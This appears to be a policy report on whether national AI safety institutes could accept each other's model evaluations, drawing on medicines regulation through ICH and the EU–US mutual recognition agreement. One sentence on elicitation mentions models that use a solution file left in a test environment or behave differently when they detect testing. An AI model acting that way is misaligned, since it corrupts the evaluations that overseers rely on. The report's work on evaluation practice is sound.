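# Could national AI institutes come to accept each other's safety tests?

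## What it means to recognize another country's test

Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which two or more governments accept each other's tests, inspections or certificates in place of their own. Governments use it for goods such as medicines, electrical products and ship equipment, so that a product that has passed the checks in one country does not have to repeat them in another. Since November 2023, governments have been setting up public institutes that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, beginning with the United Kingdom and the United States. Each government created its institute separately, and so far no institute is obliged to accept another's findings.

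Suppose a company plans to release a new model in six weeks, and institutes in three countries first want to test how much it could help someone break into a computer network. The home institute, in the company's own country, has a large technical staff and advises ministers, but it cannot stop a release. The second country's institute is part of a regulator that can keep a model off the market. The small institute, in the third country, has four testers and little computing power. Without an arrangement among the institutes, the company has to set up access three times and answer three sets of questions, and it may receive three different scores. The small institute may never manage to run a test.

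### What the institutes would be testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give the model under known conditions, with a rule for scoring its answers.

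Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on these tests in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). Its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the steps in order. Testers begin by stating exactly what they want to measure, because "breaking into a network" could mean finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it, or moving from one machine to another. They choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard to show differences between models. Then they write a protocol that specifies the wording of the prompts, the model's settings, the number of attempts and the scoring.

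The next step is elicitation, which means prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. Testers commonly make the mistake of adjusting their prompts on the same tasks they later report, which gives a misleading score. The guidance instead recommends exploring on a handful of tasks, tuning on roughly 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final run. Testers then read the logs to check whether the model refused some tasks, found a solution file left in the test environment, or behaved differently because it detected that it was under test.

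Small choices in how a test is run change the score. More "reasoning effort", a setting for how long the model works on an answer, usually raises the score. Two hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Outputs vary from run to run even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove most of the randomness.

The guidance covers only tests that software can score without a person judging each answer. It leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. For a question about network break-ins, the three institutes would probably want an agent test most.

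### Harmonization, reliance and mutual recognition

Under harmonization, the three institutes would agree on the same tasks, settings and form of report, but each would still run the test and draw its own conclusion. The company would prepare one package of access and documents instead of three. It would still go through three rounds of testing, though it could expect the scores to be closer. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) defines both harmonization and convergence, a looser process in which national rules grow more alike over time because regulators choose to adopt the same standards.

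Reliance can reduce the second authority's work without changing either country's requirements. The home institute tests the model and sends its report to the regulator abroad. The regulator gives the report real weight, perhaps adds a test in its own language or repeats one that looks doubtful, and then decides for itself. IMDRF, using wording from the World Health Organization (WHO), says the relying authority "remains independent, responsible and accountable for the decisions taken". Singapore's Health Sciences Authority already handles some medical devices this way. A manufacturer submits summary documents and shows that an agency on Singapore's list has approved the device for essentially the same use. The authority then shortens its review, but it can ask for more and it keeps the final decision. The company in the invented case would get a shorter second round, with no guarantee of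 the outcome.

Under mutual recognition, the regulator would accept the home institute's result instead of running its own test, and the home institute would do the same for models from companies on the regulator's side. Each company would go through testing only once. Because each institute gives up a lot by not examining the model itself, governments set out in a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) what each side accepts, from which testers and under what conditions. Recognition can also be one-way, so the small institute could accept the home institute's results without the home institute doing the same.

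The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) counts recognition as a type of reliance in which the receiving authority does little or no review. The two terms are still worth distinguishing, because an authority that relies on a foreign report can always ask for another test, while one that has signed a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) has mostly agreed not to.

Institutes could also test together. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an auditing organization approved by the participating regulators inspects a manufacturer once, and each regulator uses the report for its own requirements. Similarly, the institutes in the invented case could hold one joint testing session and draw three separate conclusions.

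### Four things a country can recognize

A government that "recognizes" a foreign test may be accepting the method, a particular result, the competence of the tester, or the decision to allow the product. People often confuse these, and that confusion leads to most of the disappointments in this field.

A test method consists of its tasks, prompts, settings and scoring rules. The Network's guidance is a limited agreement on method. All three institutes could accept a method and still have good reason to doubt a particular run of it, for example because the testers used a degraded copy of the model or tuned their prompts on the tasks they reported.

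A result describes how one model performed on one occasion, for instance solving 14 of 40 break-in tasks with a stated budget. The regulator can accept that number after reading the logs, but it still knows only a little about the next result from the same laboratory.

Recognizing a tester's competence means agreeing to accept its future results, which requires evidence about the tester. The World Trade Organization's rules on product testing list "adequate and enduring technical competence" as a ground for confidence in foreign results. ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, cites that clause in support of its own arrangement. The 1998 *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and the United States* provides for lists of accepted testing bodies, gives the scope of work for which each body qualifies, and lets either side contest a body with documented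 evidence. Scope matters for AI as well, because a team that is good at cyberattack tasks may know little about biology.

None of this settles whether the product may go on sale. The home government and the regulator abroad may agree that 14 tasks were solved but disagree about whether the risk is tolerable. The 1998 agreement separates test results from decisions about sale. Each side's bodies test against the importing side's requirements, the agreement does not entail "mutual acceptance of standards", and regulators keep the power to pull a product from the market. Accepting the other side's decision also requires finding that its rules protect people about as well. A later EU–US agreement, *Mutual Recognition of Certificates of Conformity for Marine Equipment*, has a separate article on the equivalence of the two sides' technical regulations.

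The gap between test results and decisions is wide for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions converge on naming kinds of evaluation but not on stating thresholds, the scores that require action. In *Looking Ahead* (2025), Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, researchers at several policy institutes, suggest that the UK institute and the EU AI Office could recognize each other's evaluation results and find consistent ways to accredit evaluation developers, with each side free to set its own risk thresholds.

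A regulator can also accept another country's decision without seeing the results behind it. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, already recognizes some foreign approvals of medicines and plans to extend this to devices, according to its *Statement of policy intent international recognition of medical devices*.

### Growing from below

In a bottom-up arrangement, existing bodies compare methods, swap reports and perhaps come to accept each other's work, without first setting up a treaty or central authority. In a top-down arrangement, states first agree on common obligations or create a central body, and national testers then work within them. The usual model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an AI counterpart to the IAEA, though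 its plan includes a phase for developing the Network. Some company leaders want a different kind of center. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body.

A process can be bottom-up even if it ends in a formal agreement. For example, two institutes might test side by side for years and then ask their governments for a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). Something similar happened with medicines, where the global bodies "sit upon the system of regional and bilateral agreements", as the regulatory specialist Pierre-Louis Lezotre told The Medicine Maker.

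### Why anyone wants it

The most common reason to recognize another country's test is to avoid repeating work. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, companies do not want to provide access in many different ways, supply the same information repeatedly or wait through rounds of tests that yield the same evidence. When the data and testing company Scale AI became an outside evaluator for the US institute, its *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* raised the prospect that developers could test a model once and share the results with a global network of institutes. Recognition saves public bodies work too. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use the work of others where possible and keep their own staff for what no foreign authority can do. An AI institute might keep its staff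 for tests in the national language, or of the systems that local hospitals and banks use.

Supporters also hope that recognition would speed up release. The standard example is medicines. Japanese patients once waited an average of three years for a new drug after its approval in Europe or the United States. The argument applies only partly to AI. Recognition saves time when a product must pass a test before it can reach the market, and in the invented case only the regulator's test can hold up release, since the home institute has no power to delay the model.

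Countries with few testers have a different reason to want institutes to share results. Those without access to a model could learn what it can do, as Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea to the test environment, so that a country could reuse evidence that a shared environment's safety controls work and check only what differs in its own setting.

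Receiving another country's test results does not give a country the ability to run the tests itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded the part that each of the ten members played in the Network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. A country in that position can read a foreign result, though it is much less clear whether it could repeat the test to check the result.

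### Five conditions

Mutual recognition between AI institutes would probably require all five items below, though the list is provisional. Plain reliance could require less, because the receiving institute can fill the gaps itself.

1. The result has a legal use on the receiving side. A foreign result can only replace something that the receiving country would otherwise do. If the law there requires a test, the home institute's result might count as that test. If the receiving institute only gives advice, its staff may read the report with interest and nothing changes for the company. Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the first institutes, those of the UK, the US and Japan. Singapore's framework, which proposes a baseline set of required safety tests, would give a foreign result something to satisfy.

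2. Testers get comparable results. The procedures need not be identical, and the *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* asks only that the two inspection systems be "sufficiently comparable". AI testing makes even that awkward. NAAIMES wants scoring to be the same everywhere, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find a model's best performance. Two careful institutes may report different scores for that reason alone.

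3. Testers can examine the product and the evidence. The UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. For a time the US government even asked developers not to give it models before release, a request that it has since dropped, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A receiving institute also needs the logs and methods behind a result, and some of these are dangerous to pass around. Canada's institute favors openness but would withhold details such as biological or cyber test data, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes its position.

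4. Results stay valid long enough to be used. If the parties to the 1998 agreement suspend a testing body, they normally go on accepting its earlier results, which makes sense for a product that stays as it was. A company can change a model, its safeguards or the way it hosts the model after the test, and the old score may then describe something that nobody uses any more.

5. Both sides gain more than they give up. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a division of labor fails when one side's results matter only in its own country or reflect its political priorities. There are costs to sharing as well. Companies may be less willing to agree to tests if the findings will travel, and governments may hold back findings about cyberattacks. In the invented case the home institute would risk the company's cooperation and get little from the small institute in exchange, unless the small institute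 can offer something that the home institute lacks, such as tests in a language that its staff do not speak.

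## Common test requirements for medicines

To make test results from different countries comparable, the medicines regulators of Europe, Japan and the United States have since 1990 agreed on many of the studies that a company must run before it sells a new drug, and on how to run them. No treaty obliged them to do so. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a drug, though some recognize each other's factory inspections.

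### Separate laws and repeated studies

In the late 1950s doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide to relieve nausea. It caused severe limb defects in about ten thousand children, and manufacturers withdrew it from most markets in 1961 and 1962. Governments responded with new medicines laws. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through controlled studies that a drug is effective as well as safe. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, the European Economic Community made approval before sale compulsory in a 1965 directive, and Japan tightened its approval rules in 1967.

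Each government relied on its own experts, and the requirements differed in detail. By the 1980s a company that wanted to sell one drug on three continents often had to repeat work. ICH (2021), the harmonization body these regulators later founded, gives examples in its *30th Anniversary Publication*. Companies ran several sets of stability studies, which measure how long a drug keeps in given heat and humidity, because each market had its own expectations. Authorities also applied their own rules to animal tests for harm to fertility and unborn young. Japan generally also wanted clinical trials on Japanese patients.

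### Europe, Paris and Brussels

The European Community faced this problem early because it wanted a single market. Directives of 1975 set common testing standards and let a company with approval in one member state ask others to extend it. The other states had to take the first approval into account, but they objected to nearly every application. A committee of national regulators then gave a nonbinding opinion. The deadlock ended only after 1995, when the new European Medicines Agency (EMA) began to assess many new drugs for the whole Union and the European Commission began to issue a single binding authorization. Even with common rules and a shared legal system, European regulators did not reliably accept each other's approvals until a central body could settle disputes.

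The arrangement now saves a good deal of work because a few member states lead on scientific assessment, and the others use the results and put their staff elsewhere. Lembit Rägo of WHO described it at a workshop summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013), and he named Sweden and the Netherlands as examples of small countries that can lead.

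Harmonization beyond Europe came out of talks among regulators. Thomas Lönngren, a former head of the EMA, traces the plan to a WHO conference of drug regulators in Paris in 1989. According to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training text for patients, the European Commission then took the initiative because differing requirements burdened applicants. In April 1990 the European industry federation, EFPIA, hosted the founding meeting of the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) in Brussels.

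The six founders of ICH were the European Community, Japan's health ministry, the FDA, and one association of research-based drug companies from each of the three regions. WHO, Canada and the European Free Trade Association attended as observers. Fernand Sauer, who represented the Commission, recalls in the anniversary publication that the regulators thought WHO was best placed to speak for patients around the world. In 1999 a British minister described ICH to Parliament as a "joint regulatory/industry project" meant to get medicines to patients with little delay (Hansard, 1999).

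### From concept paper to national rule

Guideline E6, on good clinical practice, is an example of the procedure. It sets out the duties of everyone involved in a trial on people, from the company that pays for it to the ethics board that reviews it. ICH adopted the first version in 1996. By the late 2010s trials were using designs and sources of data that the text was not written for, and ICH chose a third version, E6(R3), as a topic in June 2019, as Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy note in slides for the EMA.

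Any member or observer may propose a topic once a year. A management committee ranks the proposals, and the Assembly of all members decides. A small group then writes a concept paper, ideally within 60 days, that briefly describes the problem and the issues to resolve. The group may add a business plan on costs and benefits. The concept paper for E6(R3) was ready in November 2019, and the five formal steps followed.

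1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts the text until its technical leads can all sign it.
2. All members, including the industry associations, must reach consensus on the technical content. The regulators alone then adopt the text as a draft, which for E6(R3) they did in May 2023.
3. Each regulator consults at home under its own rules. The EMA publishes the draft, the FDA announces it in the Federal Register and Japan's ministry issues a translation. The experts then work through the comments together.
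4. The regulators adopt the final guideline. They adopted the main part of E6(R3) in January 2025.
5. Each authority brings the guideline into force through the same procedure that it uses for its own rules. E6(R3) took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the FDA published it in September 2025 as guidance, which does not legally bind companies.

The whole process took more than six years, and ICH adopted an annex on newer kinds of trial only in 2026. Work on stability testing, the most urgent topic in 1990, has also been slow. Regulators published a draft of the revised guideline, Q1, in April 2025 and the final text on 26 November 2026, according to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. If a working group on AI tests kept to this pace, developers would release several generations of models before it finished. The FDA warns that if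 any one country delays publication for long, this holds up the experts and can damage trust among them.

Regulators can adopt a guideline without following it in practice. Those that want to join ICH must already have implemented three basic guidelines and must present a plan to implement five more within five years. ICH also pays an outside body, the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), to survey about 30 companies on what regulators do in practice. The survey separately covers whether an authority has declared a guideline in force, whether it has added unjustified requirements, and whether it applies the guideline consistently. Companies' and regulators' accounts mostly agreed, and ICH uses the differences to plan training.

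### One file, and data from another population

Companies once had to rewrite the same evidence for each authority. In 2000, ICH agreed on a single format, the Common Technical Document, and it produced an electronic version in 2003. The document has five modules. The first contains regional paperwork, such as application forms and proposed labels, and each authority decides what it must include. The other four contain summaries, data on the drug's quality, reports of laboratory and animal studies, and reports of clinical trials.

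The Common Technical Document standardizes where information goes in an application, but does much less to standardize how regulators evaluate it. Participants at an Institute of Medicine workshop complained that many countries wanted metric units while the FDA wanted US ones, so companies kept two sets of data and in effect wrote two applications.

Even with an identical file, a regulator in Tokyo could reasonably doubt that a dose tested on Americans would suit Japanese patients. Guideline E5, which ICH adopted in February 1998, describes how to resolve that doubt without repeating the whole clinical program. The regulator first checks whether the foreign data would meet its own requirements. It then considers how sensitive the drug is to "ethnic factors", which include traits of the patients, such as body weight or a genetic variant that slows the breakdown of a drug, and features of their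 surroundings, such as diet, smoking and the way doctors diagnose and treat the disease. Differences between populations are more likely to matter when the harmful dose is close to the effective one, or when the body clears the drug by a single route.

If the regulator still doubts that the foreign results apply in its region, the company runs a bridging study, a limited trial there that often compares responses to several doses. If patients respond much as the earlier patients did, the regulator can rely on the foreign results. If they respond similarly but at a different dose, it can usually still rely on those results with an adjusted dose. When doctors in the region treat the disease very differently, or are unfamiliar with the class of drug, E5 recommends a controlled trial there.

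For an AI model, a short retest in the national language could serve as the bridging study. In 2017 ICH went further with guideline E17, which covers planning a single trial across several regions from the start.

### What the common requirements saved

The best evidence that harmonization cut repeated work is the change in test requirements. ICH shortened long-term toxicity studies in non-rodents from twelve months to nine. To test for cancer risk, companies may replace a two-year study on at least 500 ordinary mice with a six-month study on fewer than half as many genetically modified ones. The regulators also agreed that testing a single large dose in two animal species produced no useful information. These changes are well documented, but they do not show how much money or time companies saved.

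Savings are harder to establish. Mary Lou Valdez of the FDA told the 2013 workshop that regulators still needed a business case for harmonization and were not very good at making economic arguments. Many of the donors WHO had consulted saw no reason to pay for such efforts. In ICH's thirtieth-anniversary publication, Rägo, by then head of an international medical science council, proposed a fund for academic research on how the guidelines affect drug development and called for a shift away from decisions based on expert opinion.

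*Harmonizing health* (2025), by staff at the drug company Sanofi and at CIRS, tried to measure delay using data from 14 multinational companies on applications for new drugs in ten countries and territories. For each country or territory, it compared the median submission lag (the time between a drug's first approval anywhere and the company's application there) before the regulator joined ICH, as member or observer, with the median for 2022. It also recorded how often the regulator used reliance.

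| Market | Change in median submission lag after joining ICH | New-drug applications reviewed through reliance, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 days longer | 72.4% |
| Egypt | no figure | 45.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 71 days shorter | 37.5% |
| Malaysia | 43 days longer | 9.5% |
| Indonesia | 279 days shorter | 5.6% |
| Taiwan | 73 or 143 days shorter (the article gives both) | 3.4% |
| Brazil | 289 days shorter | 2.0% |
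| China | 622 days shorter | none |
| India | 40 days longer | none |
| South Korea | 77 days longer | none |

This is weak evidence that ICH shortens delay. It has no comparison group, and four of the nine lags grew. China, which improved by far the most, overhauled its whole drug approval system in the same years. The lag also depends on when companies choose to apply, which is affected by prices and market size as well as technical rules.

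The figures on reliance are more directly relevant to the AI institutes. *Harmonizing health* argues that shared standards lead regulators to similar views of risk, which build trust and so make reliance possible. But China and South Korea belonged to ICH in those years and relied on no other regulator, while Egypt, which in mid-2021 was neither a member nor an observer, used reliance for almost half its applications. Common requirements may help, but a regulator evidently has to decide separately to use foreign work. Even applications with proof of foreign approval often go through a full review. In Egypt, 88 percent of the applications that were fully reviewed came with an official certificate of that approval.

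Singapore made that separate decision for new drugs as well as medical devices. Its authority shortens a drug's review further when two of its chosen foreign agencies have approved the drug.

### The same drugs, separate decisions

Officials of the EMA and the FDA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016. The agencies' first decisions matched in more than 90 percent of cases. After resubmissions and re-examinations, they disagreed on only two drugs, both of which the EMA approved and the FDA did not (Brennan, 2019, *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*). Many early differences came from timing. When the FDA approved a drug on a second attempt, the company had usually supplied data that the EMA had already received during its first review.

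Agreement of this kind is easy to overrate because both agencies approve most applications. Two agencies that each approved nine in ten at random would agree 82 percent of the time. The study also covers only a few years and only drugs submitted to both agencies. Still, the two agencies work closely together. They signed a confidentiality arrangement in 2003 and run joint expert groups on subjects such as cancer and vaccines. The EMA credits this contact for much of the alignment, but stresses that each agency evaluates applications independently.

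Broader counts show larger gaps between the two agencies' approvals. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counts 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. Many of the 185 are probably drugs that companies never submitted in Europe or that the EMA had not yet decided on. For rare disease medicines, *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) describes a growing gap between the two agencies.

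Agencies can also interpret the same trial differently. *FDA first to global follow-on* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its faster routes. In 19 of 28 later European approvals, the EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis.

Regulators disagreed about lecanemab, an antibody that clears a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. The FDA gave it full approval in July 2023, but on 25 July 2024 the EMA's committee recommended refusal.

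The main trial measured decline in 1,795 participants on an 18-point scale. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66. EMA (2024) explains that the committee judged this difference too small to outweigh a risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. By then, regulators in the United States, Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Israel had approved the drug, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Eisai and Biogen to seek re-examination of the negative EMA opinion* (2024).

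The company asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding patients with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who face the highest risk. Without those 274 people, 8.9 percent of treated patients had brain swelling, compared with 12.6 percent in the whole trial. The difference in decline was slightly larger, at 0.53 points. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for this narrower group, with brain scans before and during treatment. The Commission asked for another safety review, a committee of member states failed to reach an opinion, and the Commission authorized the drug in April 2025. US doctors may still prescribe it to patients with two copies, under a prominent warning.

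No common test requirement could have prevented this, because the agencies agreed on how to run the trial and what it measured. They disagreed about how much benefit justifies how much harm, as two governments might about the 14 solved tasks in the invented AI case.

### How far it grew from below

ICH is "bottom-up" in one sense, because no treaty created it and it had no legal personality for its first 25 years. Peter Barton Hutt, an American drug lawyer, told the 2013 workshop that some of the FDA's most important harmonization efforts began without a statute, or got one only after regulators had invented them. Raymond Chua of Singapore's regulator thought standards were easier to agree on than laws because they do not intrude on sovereignty.

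Each of the three founding authorities could keep a drug off a very large market, so companies had strong reason to comply once an authority wrote an ICH guideline into its own requirements. The European member already represented a group of states that shared drug laws. The UK and US AI institutes have no comparable power over companies.

Industry had a strong motive too, since its members paid for the repeated studies. It supplied half the founding parties and half of those parties' delegates to the drafting groups. In the early 2000s the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued that ICH had weakened some safety tests in ways that suited companies and had presented the change as scientific progress. The cut from twelve months of toxicity testing to nine can be seen as an example of this, or as the removal of three months of animal testing that gave regulators no new information. ICH's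 defenders can point out that regulators and companies spent eight or nine years checking whether they could predict the results of the two-year cancer study in rats from other data before proposing to let certain drugs skip it.

Critics also complained that ICH was secretive. When ICH promised to be more open, RAPS pointed out that it had released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings. From 2013 ICH published agendas, meeting reports and work plans.

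A larger reform followed in October 2015, when ICH became an association under Swiss law, with an Assembly open to regulators and industry groups from around the world. The reform did more to widen membership than to reduce industry's influence on drafting. Only regulators may vote on guidelines, but regulators alone already signed the final text under the earlier procedure, which VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH* (2017) describes. Industry members must still agree to the technical draft at the second step.

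Poorer countries waited a long time to take part in ICH. It created a group for contact with other regions in 1999, and regulators from outside the founding regions first served as experts on its working groups in 2011. In 2021 the founding and standing members still supplied 58 percent of the experts. Nigeria and South Africa became full members only at a meeting in November 2025, 35 years after ICH was founded. ICH then had 25 members and 41 observers, according to RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore* (2025). At the same meeting, members chose the chairs and vice-chairs of ICH's two main bodies from Switzerland, Canada, Japan and the United States.

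Countries that join late adopt rules that others wrote. Supporters reply that high standards help patients everywhere, and that a regulator that doesn't meet them still gains by working toward them. James Fitzgerald, of WHO's regional office for the Americas, warned the 2013 workshop that small countries may see the economic case for harmonization as a way for large economies to enter their markets.

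Some small countries had found their own ways to use foreign work by then. Fitzgerald mentioned El Salvador, which linked its drug registration to Mexico's, while Mexico linked to the FDA.

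## Recognizing inspections under the 1998 EU–US agreement

Medicines regulators that agree on how to test a drug must still decide whether to trust each other's checks on the companies that make it. The European Community and the United States tried to settle that question for several types of product in a single mutual recognition agreement. They finished negotiating it in June 1997, signed it in London in May 1998 and brought it into effect that December. It has a general framework and annexes on medicines, medical devices, telecommunications equipment, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility (whether one appliance interferes with another) and recreational boats.

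The annexes on medicines and devices make a natural comparison because the same governments signed them on the same day and one American agency, the FDA, had to carry out both. Neither worked as planned, but the two sides rewrote the medicines annex in 2017 and now routinely rely on each other's factory inspections. The device annex never came into operation.

Even in 1998 the FDA did not promise to accept foreign reports automatically. In the rule that brought the agreement into US regulations, FDA (1998) wrote that an importing authority "may normally endorse" these reports once it had found the foreign inspectorate's regulatory system, or the foreign device assessor, equivalent. Three years of joint "confidence building" were to precede both steps.

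### Inspecting a drug factory

Testing a few tablets from a batch shows little about the rest of it, so regulators also require good manufacturing practice (GMP), the systems that control how a factory designs, runs and monitors production. A factory must obtain suitable raw materials, follow written procedures, investigate departures from them and keep a reliable testing laboratory. An inspector visits the site, compares its practices with the requirements and writes a report.

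European and American inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even when it had a strong record, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023). The 1998 annex should have ended this duplication, but the FDA acknowledges that the two sides never fully implemented it. The FDA gives no reason in that document, though the later changes suggest two.

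One difficulty was the scale of the judgment. The FDA had to find a whole foreign regulatory system equivalent to its own, and the European Community then had fifteen member states. They shared laws on medicines, but each national inspectorate had some discretion in applying them.

The other obstacle was secrecy. Inspection reports can contain trade secrets, and the FDA had no general power to share these with a foreign government without the company's written consent. In 2012 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which lets the FDA share certain trade secrets from inspections once it has certified that the other government has the legal authority and a proven ability to protect them, and has obtained a written promise to do so. It has done this for every EU country.

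FDA officials Ashley Boam and Theresa Mullin wrote in *Convergence in the Global Regulatory Village* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2023) that the same act authorized the agency to make recognition agreements with inspectorates it finds capable of inspecting to US requirements. Without that authority, goodwill between the agencies would probably not have been enough. An AI institute that tests a model under a confidentiality agreement with the developer could face the same obstacle.

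### One inspectorate at a time

In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to watch its internal audits, which check that national inspectorates work consistently. The auditors use 78 indicators. The EU added some of these, and the rest come from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a group of more than 50 regulators that includes the FDA. The auditors also accompany national inspectors into factories. After watching an audit, the FDA makes its own assessment of the country. It reads the relevant law, the rules on conflicts of interest, a sample of inspection reports, the inspectors' training records and the national list of factories.

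The FDA assesses whether a foreign authority is "capable", meaning that it has the legal power to inspect, enough money, trained inspectors without conflicts of interest, and the means to act when it finds a dangerous product. Its procedures need not match the FDA's. The EU calls a foreign inspectorate "equivalent" if its reports give enough information to judge whether a factory has met each side's legal requirements. Both assessments therefore test whether a foreign report would give its reader the information they need.

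Negotiators took almost three years to agree on the new annex, according to FDAnews' *U.S., E.U. Agree on Mutual Recognition of Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017). The text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), gave the EU until July 2017 to finish assessing the FDA, and the EU met that date. The main provisions would apply from 1 November 2017, or later if the FDA had not by then assessed at least eight member states that had sent complete files. The FDA recognized eight member states that day, namely Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and Britain, which was still a member.

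The FDA recognized the other countries in small groups, on dates listed in EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Germany, which has one of Europe's largest drug industries, was not recognized until June 2019. Slovakia came last on 11 July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed in London. The FDA then did the same for veterinary medicines, recognizing 16 national authorities in May 2023 and the last on 29 May 2026.

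The FDA began by recognizing eight countries, so the slowest inspectorate could not hold up the rest. It could also recognize a country for only some inspections. The FDA's list of recognized authorities, *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, shows that Malta's recognition excludes sterile medicines. Slovakia's covers only certain active ingredients for oral drugs, and only at factories that make nothing else.

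After recognition, each side has to keep auditing its own inspectorates and may invite the other to take part, at the visitor's expense. Either side may suspend a foreign inspectorate if it gives reasons in writing, and may then refuse even that inspectorate's earlier reports if it sees a risk to health or safety.

### What an inspector may still do alone

Under the revised annex, accepting a report means relying on its factual findings. When the FDA requests a report on a factory in France, the French authority has 30 days to send it. If the FDA has concerns about the report, it can ask the French inspectors to go back and check particular points, and they have 15 days to answer. If they decline, the FDA can do the inspection itself, and French inspectors may join.

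The FDA may inspect a French factory without first asking the French regulator to do so. Both sides keep the right to inspect any factory at any time, after notifying the other in writing, though they agree that this should be exceptional. They can also refuse a particular inspection report, for example when it contains contradictions or when defective products from that factory have turned up on the market.

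Each side also decides for itself what to do about a bad report. A European statement of noncompliance means the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU, while an FDA warning letter only advises the company of violations. The FDA does not expect two inspections of the same factory to produce identical findings. It describes an inspection as "a snapshot in time" and treats different outcomes as a reason for the inspectors to talk.

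The annex works best for routine surveillance, meaning regular checks on factories whose products are already on sale. The FDA also inspects many factories before it approves a new drug, to find out whether the data in the application are authentic and the factory can make the product consistently. It has not agreed to replace these inspections with European ones. Each inspection must fit the application under review, and the agency has a legal deadline for its decision. The FDA says it will use foreign pre-approval inspections only after the two sides have studied each other's programs thoroughly. This limit matters for AI institutes that want to test models before release, because the regulators with the longest experience of recognition have made the least progress on inspections before approval.

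The annex does not require either side to accept the other's inspections of factories outside both territories, so the FDA may ignore a Spanish report on a plant in India. After a pilot program, EU inspectors agreed that from October 2025 national authorities could, case by case, rely on FDA inspections in third countries and postpone their own. The annex still does not cover human blood, tissues and organs, or advanced therapies such as gene treatments. The EU and US have kept the possible inclusion of human vaccines under review for years.

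### What recognition saved

The FDA reports that duplicate inspections have become the exception and that it now sends inspectors to higher-risk factories. Boam and Mullin recall that when travel bans kept inspectors at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency could still assess factories and approve products using reports from partner countries. It is hard to judge how much inspection work this saves, because these accounts all come from the agency itself, which has set no target for the share of inspections it accepts from other regulators.

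Importers have a more definite benefit. EU law requires a "qualified person", an expert who certifies each batch, to ensure that imported medicines are tested again on arrival. Since 11 July 2019 that person has been able to skip the repeat tests on human medicines made and tested in the United States. Under the annex, this could begin only after the FDA had recognized every member state's authority for human medicines. American exporters therefore had a reason to want the FDA to recognize all the authorities, including those in countries where they had no factories.

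### Private assessors for medical devices

The device annex was more ambitious. In Europe, outside organizations called notified bodies do most of the checking that devices meet the law, known as conformity assessment. National authorities appoint these bodies, and a manufacturer hires one of its choice. With the body's certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its device and sell it across the Union. In the United States, the FDA does most of this work itself. For many devices of low or medium risk, a company files a 510(k) application to show that its product is equivalent to one already on sale.

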